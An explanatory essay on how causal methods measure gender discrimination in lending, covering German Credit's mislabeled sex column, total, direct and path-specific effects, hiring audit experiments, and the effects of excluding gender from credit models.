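In German Credit, one column combines sex with marital status. The original documentation at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets, assigned each code in that column to men only or to women only. For example, the first code was for divorced or separated men, and the second was for women.

These labels were wrong. According to the documentation for a corrected version of the dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), women who are not single share the second code with single men, and "sex cannot be recovered from the variable". The list of codes also doesn't include widowed women in any of the female categories.

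In the preprint, Majumdar and colleagues describe sorting the borrowers into men and women by the original labels, so the group they call women includes an unknown number of single men. Kanubala and colleagues also used the original version of the dataset, which offers no other way to identify women.

The labeling error puts single men in the women's group. Single men may be younger than married men or need less money for a household, and a bank in the 1970s may have preferred to lend to married men. Any of these could produce a gap between the two groups even if the bank treated women and men the same. The error could also hide a real gap. Random errors would probably have made the groups look more alike, so the estimated effects could have served as a lower limit, but with this error they can't. The results describe a difference between two mixtures of sex and marital status, and there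 is no way to recover the effect of gender from them.

According to the corrected documentation, the loan amounts are the result of a "monotonic transformation", and both the original amounts and the type of transformation are unknown. Such a transformation can keep the loans in order of size while changing the differences between them, so the effects in the table are not real sums in Deutsche Marks.

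The transformation of the loan amounts also makes the direct share unreliable. For example, a woman who borrowed 1,000 marks might have borrowed 2,000 as a man with the same covariates and 4,000 as a man with the covariates she would have had as a man. In marks, the direct effect is 1,000 out of a total of 3,000, or 33%. If the published figures were logarithms of the real amounts, each doubling would count equally and the direct share would be 50%. Even with a perfect record of each borrower's sex, an auditor could not tell from the published figures what share of the gap in marks was direct. The loan durations were not transformed, but estimates for them still depend on the faulty sex column.

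Majumdar and colleagues argue that the similar findings of the 2024 linear analysis support their own. The agreement suggests that the network and the linear model fit roughly the same pattern in the data, but it can't show that the pattern has anything to do with gender, because both analyses compare the same mislabeled groups.

Many others have used the column this way. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness and found that German Credit was the third most popular dataset, with 35 uses. It notes that researchers kept treating sex as a usable variable for years after the correction, and it advises readers to consider such experiments "noisy at best". That understates the problem for an audit of gender, because noise would average out in a large enough sample and this error would not.

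German Credit would be a poor guide to lending today even if its sex column were correct. Its 1,000 loans date from 1973 to 1975. The sample was deliberately drawn to include 300 bad loans, a far higher share than in the bank's actual lending, so the medians give too much weight to the terms of loans that went wrong.

The German results should not be treated as evidence about gender. Without them, the audit has no dataset in which the direct effect accounts for most of the gap in loan amounts. The only remaining mostly direct effect is on instalments at Home Credit, where women pay less.

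### Choosing borrowers with an equalized-odds predictor

Many lenders hope to make their decisions fair by adjusting the software that predicts who will repay. One common standard, equalized odds, requires that women and men who would repay have the same chance of approval, and that women and men who would default also have the same chance. Majumdar and colleagues tested whether a predictor that meets this standard would also remove the gaps in loan terms. They kept only the test loans that the predictor would have approved and measured the effects again. The mortgage data don't record repayment, so there the predictor used the applicant's acceptance of the loan instead.

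The next table shows the effects on loan amount of changing women to men.

| Dataset | Total: all test loans | Total: selected loans | Direct: all test loans | Direct: selected loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (dollars) | +30,000 | +28,000 | +7,000 | +7,000 |
| Texas (dollars) | +19,000 | +21,000 | +3,000 | +3,000 |
| Home Credit (rupees) | +7,834 | +8,607 | −797 | −973 |
| German Credit (marks) | +272 | +190 | +133 | +117 |

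The total effect fell slightly in New York (the paper's text gives $27,000, but its table gives $28,000) and rose in Texas and at Home Credit. The effects on Home Credit's instalments also changed little. For women, the total effect rose from 1,005 to 1,032 rupees and the direct effect fell from 708 to 694. The only large reduction was in German Credit, where the total effect on women's loan amounts fell by about 30%, though the two groups in that dataset are not really women and men.

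This outcome is almost inevitable, because the predictor only selects which loans to keep and doesn't change their terms. It could close a gap in loan size only by selecting a different mix of borrowers, such as fewer of the men with the largest loans, and equalized odds doesn't require that. A mortgage lender could therefore adopt a predictor that meets the standard, keep setting loan amounts as before, and still lend women in New York about $28,000 less than they would have received as men.

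## The view that the total effect measures discrimination

Suppose two engineers do the same work equally well, but their employer pays the man $60,000 and the woman $50,000. A bank lends everyone three times their income, so he can borrow $180,000 and she can borrow $150,000. The direct effect of gender on her loan is zero, because the bank would lend a man on $50,000 the same amount. The total effect is $30,000. People who measure discrimination by the total effect think that an audit reporting zero has missed the harm, because the audit held her salary constant and the harm reached her through her salary.

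Holding her salary constant also gives her the wrong comparison. A man who earns $50,000 from this employer probably has a less demanding job than she does or performs less well in his. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, argue that if women must work harder than men to reach a given salary, comparing a woman with men on the same salary ignores her extra effort.

Credit scores raise the same problem, since a woman may have a thinner credit record today because a lender turned her down years ago. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* describes a similar dispute about race. Three Federal Reserve economists found far less racial discrimination in US mortgage lending in 2018 and 2019 than earlier research had found for 1990. Both studies adjusted for credit scores and for how heavily applicants had borrowed. The journalist Michael Hobbes mocked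 this approach, arguing that anyone who first removes the influence of every other racist system will find no racism.

### Counterfactual fairness

The total-effect standard comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which calls a decision about someone counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group and had everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly. A lender meets this standard for loan size if the total effect of gender is zero for every borrower.

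Kusner and colleagues apply the idea to loan defaults. In their example, a prejudiced employer rejects a qualified job applicant because of a protected trait, and being out of work makes the applicant more likely to default. A lender that predicted defaults perfectly would rate this person a worse risk than if the employer had not been prejudiced. The prediction is accurate but counterfactually unfair, so predicting repayment accurately is not enough to meet the standard.

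A lender also can't meet this standard just by ignoring gender. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose aggressive customers tend to choose red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to choose red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car color will overcharge them, even if it doesn't know their race. In a simple linear model, adding race to the formula makes the prices fair, because the insurer can then separate a taste for red from aggressive driving.

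A lender could comply by relying only on things that gender does not affect, including its estimates of each applicant's personal factors. For example, the first invented bank would treat the woman earning $46,000 like a man earning $56,000.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, a simpler standard that requires decisions to have the same distribution in each group. They show that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, arguing that demographic parity concerns groups while counterfactual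 fairness concerns individuals.

Suppose one woman has a loan of $100,000 and another has $200,000, but each would have had the other's loan if she were a man. If men's loans are also split evenly between the two amounts, the bank satisfies demographic parity even though gender changes what both women get. We cannot rule this out from the records alone. The two standards coincide only if we also assume that the loan each woman would have had as a man has the same rank among men's loans as her actual loan has among women's.

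Majumdar and colleagues extended counterfactual fairness from predictions to loan terms, but they do not treat every total effect as discrimination. They think a gap may count as discrimination in fields like hiring and admissions, where the true outcome is often unavailable, but that borrowers' repayment may explain a gap in lending.

### Discrimination among equally qualified people

Economists have developed a more selective version of the total-effect view. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) divide total discrimination into direct and systemic parts. In a full draft of the article (2024), they define direct discrimination as treating people from different groups differently when the decision-maker otherwise has the same information about them. Systemic discrimination is the disparity that arises because other people, such as teachers or previous employers, discriminated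 directly and so changed that information. Total discrimination is the sum of the two, measured among people with the same qualification.

The researcher must choose the qualification, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. At the second invented bank, women earn 50, men earn 60 (in thousands of dollars), and the gap in loans is 44. Suppose men work longer hours, and a woman who worked the same hours as the average man would earn 54. The remaining difference of 6 arises because employers pay women less for the same work.

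| What the women and men have in common | Gap in loans |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 44 |
| Hours worked (at the men's average) | 32 |
| Income | 12 to 14 |

The 44 is the unconditional total effect, and the 12 to 14 is direct discrimination alone. The 32 is the sum of 14 in direct discrimination by the bank and 18 in systemic discrimination. The 18 is the bank's multiple for women, 3, times the 6 of unequal pay. Someone who reports 44 as discrimination assumes that women and men would have the same incomes if nobody discriminated.

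The choice can even reverse the result. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients.

- One gives doctors identical files and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often for white patients.
- Another has patients tell identical medical histories to the nurse who prepares the file. White patients now get slightly more recommendations, because nurses describe their histories in more serious language and doctors only partly correct for this.
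- A third compares patients who have the same underlying cancer status and finds a large advantage for white patients, who are more likely to know their family's medical history.

None of the three has made a mistake. Onuchic (2023) points out in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that we often need to specify in what ways people must be equal to merit equal treatment.

### Two experiments on hiring

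An ordinary experiment on discrimination changes the name on an application and leaves the rest alone, so it measures only the direct part. Bohren and colleagues developed the iterated audit to measure the systemic part as well, by estimating how discrimination at an earlier stage changes the application and how the later decision-maker responds to that change. The experimenter can give the applicants different pasts because they are fictitious. Both of their field experiments concern hiring rather than lending.

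In one experiment, Bohren and colleagues tested for racial discrimination at car firms, where earlier research had found a particularly large racial gap in callbacks. They sent out about 1,000 fictitious applications under distinctively white or Black names. Some listed one previous job and others listed none.

| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
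| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

An ordinary audit of experienced applicants would measure only the 4-point gap. But firms are much less likely to call Black applicants about a first job, so fewer of them get the experience that would help them later. To estimate this effect, Bohren and colleagues counted local job openings and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. The managers said 55% for people without experience. If applicants apply for eight first jobs, the median number of openings, and their chances at each are independent, about 70% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants will get one.

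Bohren and colleagues estimate that at the median number of openings, total discrimination in later hiring is nearly double direct discrimination. The systemic share is smaller when there are very few jobs, because hardly anyone gets experience, and when there are very many, because almost everyone does. The callback gaps come from the experiment, but the estimate of total discrimination also depends on the managers' recollections and on a model of how people find work.

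The other experiment concerned gender and letters of recommendation. Bohren and colleagues gave a large language model identical résumés under male and female names and had it write the letters. The letters differed in ways that earlier studies had found in letters by people. A man had "independently spearheaded" projects, for example, while a woman had "reliably developed" software. The researchers then recruited 296 managers who hire for science and technology jobs. Each manager rated four candidates on how likely they would be to advance them and what hourly wage they would expect to pay. The candidates came from three sets:

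- A: a male name with a letter written for a man
- B: a female name with a letter written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed
- C: a female name with a letter written for a woman

| Comparison | Type of discrimination | Hiring likelihood | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | Direct | Small, not significant | Small, not significant, slightly favors women |
| B with C | Systemic | 26.6% of a standard deviation lower | 42.7% lower |
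| A with C | Total | 28.6% lower | 31.4% lower |

The percentages for wages are also shares of a standard deviation. An audit that changed only the name would have found almost no effect, although women with letters written for women did clearly worse. This is good evidence that an earlier stage can cause substantial harm even when the direct effect is near zero. It is weaker evidence about how much real letters harm women, because no human referee wrote these. Bohren and colleagues also could not identify the wording responsible, since scores for traits such as leadership and ability explained little of the gap.

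### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri apply the total-effect view to individual loan applications. They start from situation testing, in which an investigator finds the women and the men whose finances most resemble those of a woman who has complained, and compares how often the bank rejected each group. In counterfactual situation testing, the investigator chooses the women in the same way but looks for men whose finances most resemble those she would have had as a man. Comparing groups rather than two individuals also allows a test of statistical significance, which courts often want.

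They illustrate the method with a woman who earns $35,000 and whose application a bank rejects. According to their causal model, she would have earned $50,796 as a man, almost $16,000 more, and had more in her account. The simulated bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. As a man, she would have reached only about $120,000 and been rejected too, so her gender made no difference to this decision.

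It does make a difference for women closer to the threshold. The simulated data contain 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women. Using groups of 15, ordinary situation testing identifies 55 possible cases of discrimination, while the counterfactual version identifies those 55 and 233 more. In the additional cases, the bank rejected 92% of the women and 99% of the men whose salary and savings were similar to the applicant's, but only 5% of the men who resembled her male counterfactual. The bank therefore treated these applicants no worse than men with similar finances, so only someone who already accepts the total-effect view would call the 233 cases discrimination.

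The number of extra cases also depends on how strongly the causal model connects the protected trait to the covariates. Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the simulation so that women had lower salaries and balances. When they applied an invented admissions rule to real law school data, they found 256 cases by race with the counterfactual version and 33 with the ordinary one, but only 78 and 77 by gender.

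### Responsibility and choice

The obvious objection is that a lender is not responsible for every difference that contributes to the total effect. The bank that lends everyone three times their income, for example, did not set the engineers' salaries. In the New York mortgages, roughly $23,000 of the $30,000 total effect came through the covariates. Some differences in covariates may also reflect borrowers' choices. At Home Credit, some women may have needed smaller loans because they chose cheaper goods.

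Defenders of the view reply that measuring a harm and assigning blame for it are separate tasks. Alvarez and Ruggieri call their results prima facie evidence, meaning that they are enough to require an answer from the bank. The bank may still be able to justify its use of income. They concede that looking for this kind of discrimination in an unequal society can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy", but they think it is useful to show that a bank's criteria are not neutral. Knowing where a harm began also helps decide who should act. At the car firms, the results suggest starting with the people who hire for first jobs.

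This reply is persuasive, but if the total effect measures only what a woman loses, it cannot by itself show that the lender discriminated. It may not even measure a wrong done by someone else, because it also includes the effects of any differences that women freely chose. At the second bank, the indirect effect of 30 consists of 18 from unequal pay and 12 from shorter hours. The bank's records contain incomes but not the reasons for them, so an auditor could not separate the two.

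But people's choices can depend on discrimination. In an experiment in an earlier version of their paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) randomly divided participants into two groups who worked for two companies at once. One company paid one of the groups less for the same effort. Members of that group who expected this worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, even though it treated everyone alike. Bohren and colleagues say it is still debated whether differences in preferences should count as discrimination, and their method lets a researcher include or exclude them.

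How much a lender can do about an inherited disadvantage depends on what kind it is. Bohren and colleagues distinguish past discrimination that makes people look less able than they are from past discrimination that leaves them with less. If a credit score understates how reliably women repay, a lender can correct for the error and may profit from doing so. A lender can't correct for a low salary in the same way, because the woman has to repay the loan out of it. The woman earning $46,000 at the first bank would have borrowed $175,000 as a man. Lending her that much now would remove the total effect on her loan, but her salary would stay the same and her debt would rise from about 3.0 to 3.8 times her income.

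## The view that only the direct effect is discrimination

People who count only the direct effect as discrimination think the first invented bank shortchanged the woman earning $46,000 by $5,000, not by the full $35,000.

The case for this view is that a lender should answer for its own conduct. The bank that lends everyone three times their income has a total effect of $30,000 on the underpaid engineer's loan. In a town where women earned the same as they would as men, the same rule would have a total effect of zero. If the total effect measured discrimination, the bank could start or stop discriminating because a local factory changed its wages. The direct effect is zero in both places. Pearl makes a similar point about a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which can cause clots, so its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it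 would be to become pregnant without it. Its direct effect is a more stable biological fact.

Pearl's main example is hiring. In a lawsuit over sex discrimination, the employer has to show that sex does not directly influence its decisions. How sex affects qualifications and how qualifications affect hiring are not in dispute. Pearl's average direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. A bank could start treating men's loan applications this way tomorrow, and experiments that randomize the gender on applications can test whether it does.

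Some philosophers go further and, according to *Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2020), regard indirect discrimination as a legal device for reducing inequality between groups, not as a distinct kind of discrimination.

### Software that never receives gender

Pearl's test suits a manager or loan officer who can see the applicant's gender, but much lending software never receives it. In 2019, a man got an Apple Card credit limit 20 times his wife's, although her credit record was better. Apple's partner, Goldman Sachs, answered that "we do not know your gender or marital status", and New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law. Anton Ovchinnikov, a professor of management analytics, discusses the case in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* and argues that a lender can discriminate by gender without considering it.

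If a model has no input for gender, the direct effect of gender on its decisions is zero by construction. An auditor who changes "woman" to "man" in an applicant's record and runs the model again will get the same decision every time, so passing this test shows only that gender is not an input.

An auditor who doesn't know every variable the model uses may fail to find that the direct effect is zero. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing bias in algorithmic decisions cannot rely on blind approaches* gives the type of phone people own and the apps they install as possible proxies for gender, meaning variables that partly reveal it. If a lender's model uses phone type but the auditor's data omit it, women and men with the same recorded covariates may get different loans. The gap would look like a direct effect of gender, although the model never received gender.

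*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* uses matching as an alternative to the flip. For a woman in the data, the program finds the man with the most similar finances among those with the same recorded outcome, and it can discard matches that are too distant. The researchers decide which features count as finances. Each must reflect the ability to repay, be legal to use and not be a strong proxy for a protected trait. The man's other features, such as his type of job, can differ from hers, so the comparison can detect proxies that a flip would miss.

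The program also compares which features drove the model's score for each person. With an ordinary model, about 68% of people in German Credit got the same decision as their match but for different reasons. We can't learn much about gender from that result, because German Credit doesn't reliably record it. The paper's mortgage test concerned race, and its other real dataset with a gender comparison was about income, not loans.

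The researchers do not claim that these matches are causally valid. A man with similar finances is not the man a woman would have been, and he may differ from her in ways unrelated to gender. The method also suits loan terms poorly, because the financial features it matches on include the amount and duration of the loan. The program would tend to match a woman who got a small loan with a man who also got one, so any gap in loan size would largely disappear from the comparison.

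### How leaving out gender can hurt women

A model can give men and women with identical files the same risk estimate and still overestimate the women's risk. In an example from INSEAD Knowledge, a woman with three years of work experience is as good a risk as a man with five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among applicants with three years of experience, 5% of women and 10% of men default, and that the lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk is above 8%. If 80% of past borrowers with three years of experience were men, a model without gender estimates all these applicants' risk at 9%, the group average, so the lender rejects the women even though their risk is 5%.

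| Model | Estimated risk: women | Estimated risk: men | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 5% | 10% | Approves women, rejects men |
| Leaves out gender | 9% | 9% | Rejects everyone |
| Leaves out gender, trained on equal numbers of women and men | 7.5% | 7.5% | Approves everyone |

Gender has a direct effect only in the model that uses it, which is the only model that estimates both groups' risk correctly. On the direct-effect view, that model discriminates against men, while the model that leaves out gender and rejects everyone does not discriminate, even though it turns away women who meet the lender's own standard.

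Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, estimated how much this could matter in practice. They used public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, the lender that also appears in the counterfactual audit. They trained models to predict default and simulated lending decisions under three kinds of law:

- Lenders may collect applicants' gender and use it in their models, as in Singapore.
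- Lenders may collect gender but not use it in individual decisions, as in the European Union.
- Lenders may neither collect nor use gender, as in the United States for loans other than mortgages.

In one simulation, letting the models use gender cut rejections of women by 30% to 50% and left the rejection rate for men unchanged, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*. Banning gender multiplied the study's measure of discrimination by nearly 2.8 and reduced profits by about 0.25%. The discrimination measure is based on positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay, so it does not measure the direct effect of gender.

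Kelley and colleagues attribute the harm in traditional statistical models to the missing variable, as in the invented example. In machine learning models, they found that the harm came from changes in training. Some variables predict repayment well only in combination with gender, so a model that can't use gender may drop them too.

The 30% to 50% figure is somewhat uncertain because the simulation rejects people to whom Home Credit had already lent, and the applicants Home Credit turned away might have been different. Ovchinnikov's explanation also relies on women being a minority of past borrowers, but the 80% share of men in his example is a global average, not Home Credit's own figure.

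Data from two other lenders show smaller changes in the same direction. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, studied about 79,000 car loans from a European bank. Women were 27% of the borrowers and were less likely to miss two payments in a row (1.3% against 1.8% of men). Andreeva and Matuszyk built one model with gender and one without, then compared the results for unmarried customers, because husbands often apply on behalf of married couples. With the overall rejection rate set at 60%, the model without gender rejected 54% of the women and 65% of the men, while the model with gender rejected 45% of the women and 71% of the men. Because the overall rate was fixed, approving more women meant approving fewer men. The two models predicted default about equally well, so the bank had little commercial reason to prefer either.

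Coots and colleagues found an even smaller change. The online lender they audited withheld its risk scores, so they built a substitute model from the same information. Adding gender and race to the substitute model corrected its overestimate of women's risk, and would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered men's by 0.5 points.

Defenders of the direct-effect view can reply that these studies measure how accurately a lender judges women as a group, not whether it treats individuals equally. In the invented example, 90% of the men with three years of experience would repay, but the model that uses gender rejects them all. Each could fairly complain that he would have been approved if he were a woman. This is a serious objection to using gender, but the women have a similar complaint about the model that doesn't use it, because it rejects them based on a record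 made mostly by men.

Defenders can also support remedies that keep gender out of individual decisions, such as training the model on equal numbers of women and men. Kelley and colleagues found that this kind of rebalancing reduced discrimination, with varying losses of accuracy and profit. But rebalancing only partly corrects loan terms. In the example, the rebalanced model still estimates the women's risk at 7.5% when it is 5%, so a lender that bases interest rates on estimated risk would charge them too much.

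### Proxies and guessed gender

Removing gender from a model changes how it uses the other variables. When Andreeva and Matuszyk took gender out of their car-loan model, the advantage it gave people in mostly female occupations grew by about a fifth. Occupation had partly become a proxy for gender, which in this case helped women. Also removing marital status, income and occupation made the predictions significantly less accurate.

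This complicates one use Pearl proposes for the indirect effect. If the law stopped employers from asking about gender, and nothing else revealed it, the indirect effect would predict the difference in hiring that remained. At the second invented bank, the equivalent prediction is that hiding gender would cut the gap in loans from 44 to 30. But this assumes the bank keeps the rest of its rule. A lender that retrains its model without gender gets a new rule, and the gap under that rule could be larger or smaller.

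A lender can also guess an applicant's gender and use the guess. Kelley and colleagues trained a second model to predict gender from the rest of the file. It was up to 91% accurate, and using its guesses reduced their measure of discrimination by almost 70%. A lender could use the same technique to offer women less. Either way, recorded gender would have no direct effect, so flipping the gender field would change nothing.

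Defenders can reasonably reply that a loan officer who sees the name Mary on a form is also guessing the applicant's gender, and that guessing doesn't make the decision neutral. The direct effect should therefore include the effect of gender as the lender perceives it or infers it from other covariates. This closes the loophole but makes the test harder to apply, because a mostly female occupation might indicate both gender and a steady job, and a model has no intentions that could settle which of the two it is using. *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination* argues that some of the usual distinctions between direct and indirect discrimination appear not to apply to algorithms.

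### When earlier loans shape today's file

A file can also contain the results of the lender's own past decisions. Suppose a bank once gave a woman a credit card limit of $5,000 but would have given her $10,000 had she been a man. She owes $2,500, which is half her limit but would have been a quarter of the higher one. Credit scores usually fall as people use more of their limit, so her score is 680 instead of 720.

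The bank now offers personal loans of $250 for every point an applicant scores above 600, regardless of gender. With her score of 680 she can borrow $20,000, but as a man she could have borrowed $30,000. The direct effect on this loan is zero, because a man with the same score would also get $20,000. But the whole $10,000 difference began with the bank's own direct discrimination.

MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) suggests that the algorithm in the Apple Card case probably learned to continue a historical pattern of women receiving less credit. This was a conjecture, not an audit result. Some philosophers discussed in *Direct and Indirect Discrimination* see indirect discrimination in general as a side effect of earlier direct discrimination.

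Defenders of this view can reply that the bank discriminated when it set the card limit, and that an audit of that decision would have found a direct effect of $5,000. They can add that counting the harm again in the new loan would blame the bank twice for one act. This reply is reasonable if someone audited the card limits, but otherwise the bank may never be held responsible for the discrimination.

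A better reply is to treat the old limit as one of the bank's decisions, not as a fact about the woman. The auditor would then use a path-specific counterfactual, changing her gender along the causal path through the old limit while holding her income and spending fixed. This gives an effect of $10,000 and fits the principle that a lender is responsible for its own conduct. The auditor would need records of the old limits and an estimate of how much they affected her score. If a different bank had set the limit, today's lender would have done nothing wrong on this view, although the woman would still be $10,000 short.

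## The view that each covariate must be justified, and repayment as the test

Gender can affect a loan through other causal paths besides an old credit card limit, and many people would accept some of these paths but not others. They might accept that a bank lends less to a woman because she earns less, but object if it also lends her less because she is a receptionist. On this middle view, an auditor decides which paths are acceptable and counts only the effect along the others as discrimination.

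*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) illustrates the appeal of this view with graduate admissions at Berkeley. Among 4,526 applicants, 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women got in. The gap arose entirely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam do not think an effect of gender through choice of department is unfair, although it is part of the total effect. The direct-effect view gives the same answer here, but it gives a different one when a decision relies on a covariate that it shouldn't.

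### Marking the paths

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, apply the idea to race and loans. They accept the path through income, because it is reasonable to refuse a loan to someone who earns too little. They reject the path through zip code, which can stand in for race. They count any path through an unjustified covariate as indirect discrimination, whatever else it passes through.

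A third invented bank shows how much depends on that rule. It lends three times income, and adds $5,000 for technicians and $2,000 for men. Technicians earn $6,000 more than receptionists, and men earn $4,000 more than women in the same job. A female receptionist earns $40,000 and borrows $120,000. As a man, she would have been a technician earning $50,000 and would have borrowed $157,000. Gender therefore has a total effect of $37,000 on her loan, through four paths.

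| Path from gender to the loan | Effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | $2,000 |
| Through income only (unequal pay for the same job) | $12,000 |
| Through occupation only (the bank's bonus for technicians) | $5,000 |
| Through occupation, then income (receptionists' lower pay) | $18,000 |

Someone who accepts both income and occupation counts only the $2,000. Someone who accepts income but rejects occupation counts $25,000 under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, because the $18,000 also passes through occupation. The bank could fairly complain that this holds it responsible for receptionists' low pay after everyone agreed that it may rely on income. If only its bonus for technicians is unacceptable, the figure is $7,000.

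An auditor may not be able to calculate the $7,000 from loan records. Isolating the bonus requires treating the woman as a technician when calculating the bonus but as a receptionist when calculating her income. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that observational data cannot determine an effect when one covariate has to take two different values in this way. The calculation is possible here only because the example supplies simple, additive rules.

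Zhang and colleagues deal with such cases by altering the causal graph until they can estimate the effect. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call this "redefining success", because a fair result in the altered graph need not be fair in reality. Nabi and Shpitser would rather collect more data, or estimate the effect along a larger set of paths that includes the disputed ones. That effect is an upper limit if all the paths change the outcome in the same direction. They do at the third bank, so an auditor could report that the unacceptable effect is at most $25,000.

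### Who decides which paths are acceptable

Someone has to mark the paths before these methods can measure the effect along them. Nabi and Shpitser call this choice a "domain specific issue". For example, a strength test may be a fair requirement for a construction job but not for an accounting job, even if it excludes the same women from both. Similarly, *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) makes the choice depend on ethical standards and on what the variables mean in each setting.

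Researchers' choices about which paths to reject in credit decisions are hard to reconcile. Nabi and Shpitser imagine banks using a model of people's incomes to find reliable borrowers. They reject the path through marital status but allow paths through education, occupation and working hours. Chiappa and Gillam, using the German Credit dataset, reject the paths through savings, checking account and housing. Most lenders would probably defend their use of savings more readily than their use of occupation, and Chiappa and Gillam don't explain why they reject the path through savings.

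Chiappa and Gillam also leave the loan's amount and duration uncorrected. If a bank gave women longer loans that were harder to repay, their method would treat the resulting defaults as a fair reason to rate women as riskier borrowers.

After marking the paths, a lender can correct the covariates on the unacceptable paths instead of discarding them. Suppose the direct path and all paths through occupation are unacceptable at the third bank. Chiappa and Gillam's method would treat the receptionist as a technician and raise her income to $46,000, what a female technician with her personal factors would earn. It would also remove the bank's preference for men by giving her the extra $2,000. Her loan would be $145,000, still $12,000 less than she would borrow as a man, because the bank is allowed to use income even where employers pay women less for the same job.

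Nabi and Shpitser instead fit the model that best matches the data while keeping the unacceptable effect close to zero. To predict an outcome for a new person, they average over the affected covariates, which throws away information about that person. Chiappa and Gillam compared this method with their own on a dataset used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Accuracy was about 82% with no fairness constraint and 72% with Nabi and Shpitser's method. Chiappa and Gillam's method reached about 80% partway through training but fell to 74% with further training.

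### The objection that everyone could do better

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying path-specific fairness, a rule of this kind, is almost always "Pareto dominated", which means that there is at least one other policy that everyone concerned would prefer. In college admissions, for example, a committee might accept the effect of race through academic preparation but reject its effect through access to test coaching. Its policy satisfies path-specific fairness if the share of each group that the college admits would stay the same after changing race along the unacceptable path alone.

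Suppose a bank can make one more loan and must choose between two women. It estimates that one, a teacher, has a 95% chance of repaying and the other, a receptionist, has a 90% chance. The bank has marked occupation as unacceptable, and correcting for it raises the receptionist's estimate to 96%, so she gets the loan. If the bank lent to the teacher instead, it could expect more repayment and would still lend to the same number of women. People who care about repayment, about lending to women or about both would have no reason to object.

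The theorem applies to yes-or-no decisions when resources are too limited to approve every applicant. It assumes that everyone agrees on how to rank applicants within each group, although they may disagree about how much it matters to include more women. It also assumes that applicants' value to the decision-maker varies smoothly, without large numbers of ties. "Almost always" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they depend on coincidences in the distribution of applicants that a slight change would remove.

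The ranking condition is the most open to challenge. Someone may think the receptionist has the better claim because she was steered into a worse job. That person does not agree that the teacher ranks higher, so the theorem does not apply to them. Nabi and Shpitser had already accepted the loss of efficiency. In their view, a fair method has to ignore some information, because using all of it as effectively as possible makes the decision discriminatory.

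This reply is convincing if the 90% estimate is too low. If the estimate is accurate, the receptionist is more likely to default, and she would bear part of the cost of the bank's correction. The theorem is also a weaker objection to rules about loan terms than to rules about approval, because a bank that sets amounts can lend something to both women.

### Repayment as a justification

A lender that has to justify a covariate will usually say that it predicts repayment, which is similar to the American legal idea of business necessity. But prediction alone is an easy test to pass. In the European car-loan data that Andreeva and Matuszyk studied, occupation helped predict default but was also partly a proxy for gender.

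Majumdar and colleagues ask instead whether the borrower would have repaid on other terms. They regard a gap in loan terms as potentially discriminatory if it does not lead to better outcomes for the borrowers subject to it. For each borrower, they estimate whether the outcome would change if the person, otherwise unchanged, received the terms they would have had under the other gender. The test has a total and a direct version, which take those terms from the total and direct effects respectively.

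The woman at the first invented bank who earns $46,000 borrowed $140,000. The total version tests whether she would repay $175,000, and the direct version tests whether she would repay $145,000, in both cases out of her real salary. That is the right test of the bank's conduct, because the bank can change her loan but not her salary.

The next table gives the results as percentages of the people who had each outcome. In the mortgage data, a good outcome means the applicant accepted the bank's offer, not that the borrower repaid.

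| Dataset | Terms applied | Bad outcome becomes good: total | Direct | Good outcome becomes bad: total | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages | Men's terms to women | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| | Women's terms to men | 3.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Texas mortgages | Men's terms to women | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| | Women's terms to men | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Home Credit | Men's terms to women | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.25% | 0.08% |
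| | Women's terms to men | 2.46% | 1.36% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| German Credit | Men's terms to women | 4.25% | 4.25% | 2.70% | 1.35% |
| | Women's terms to men | 12.33% | 12.33% | 0.97% | 0.48% |

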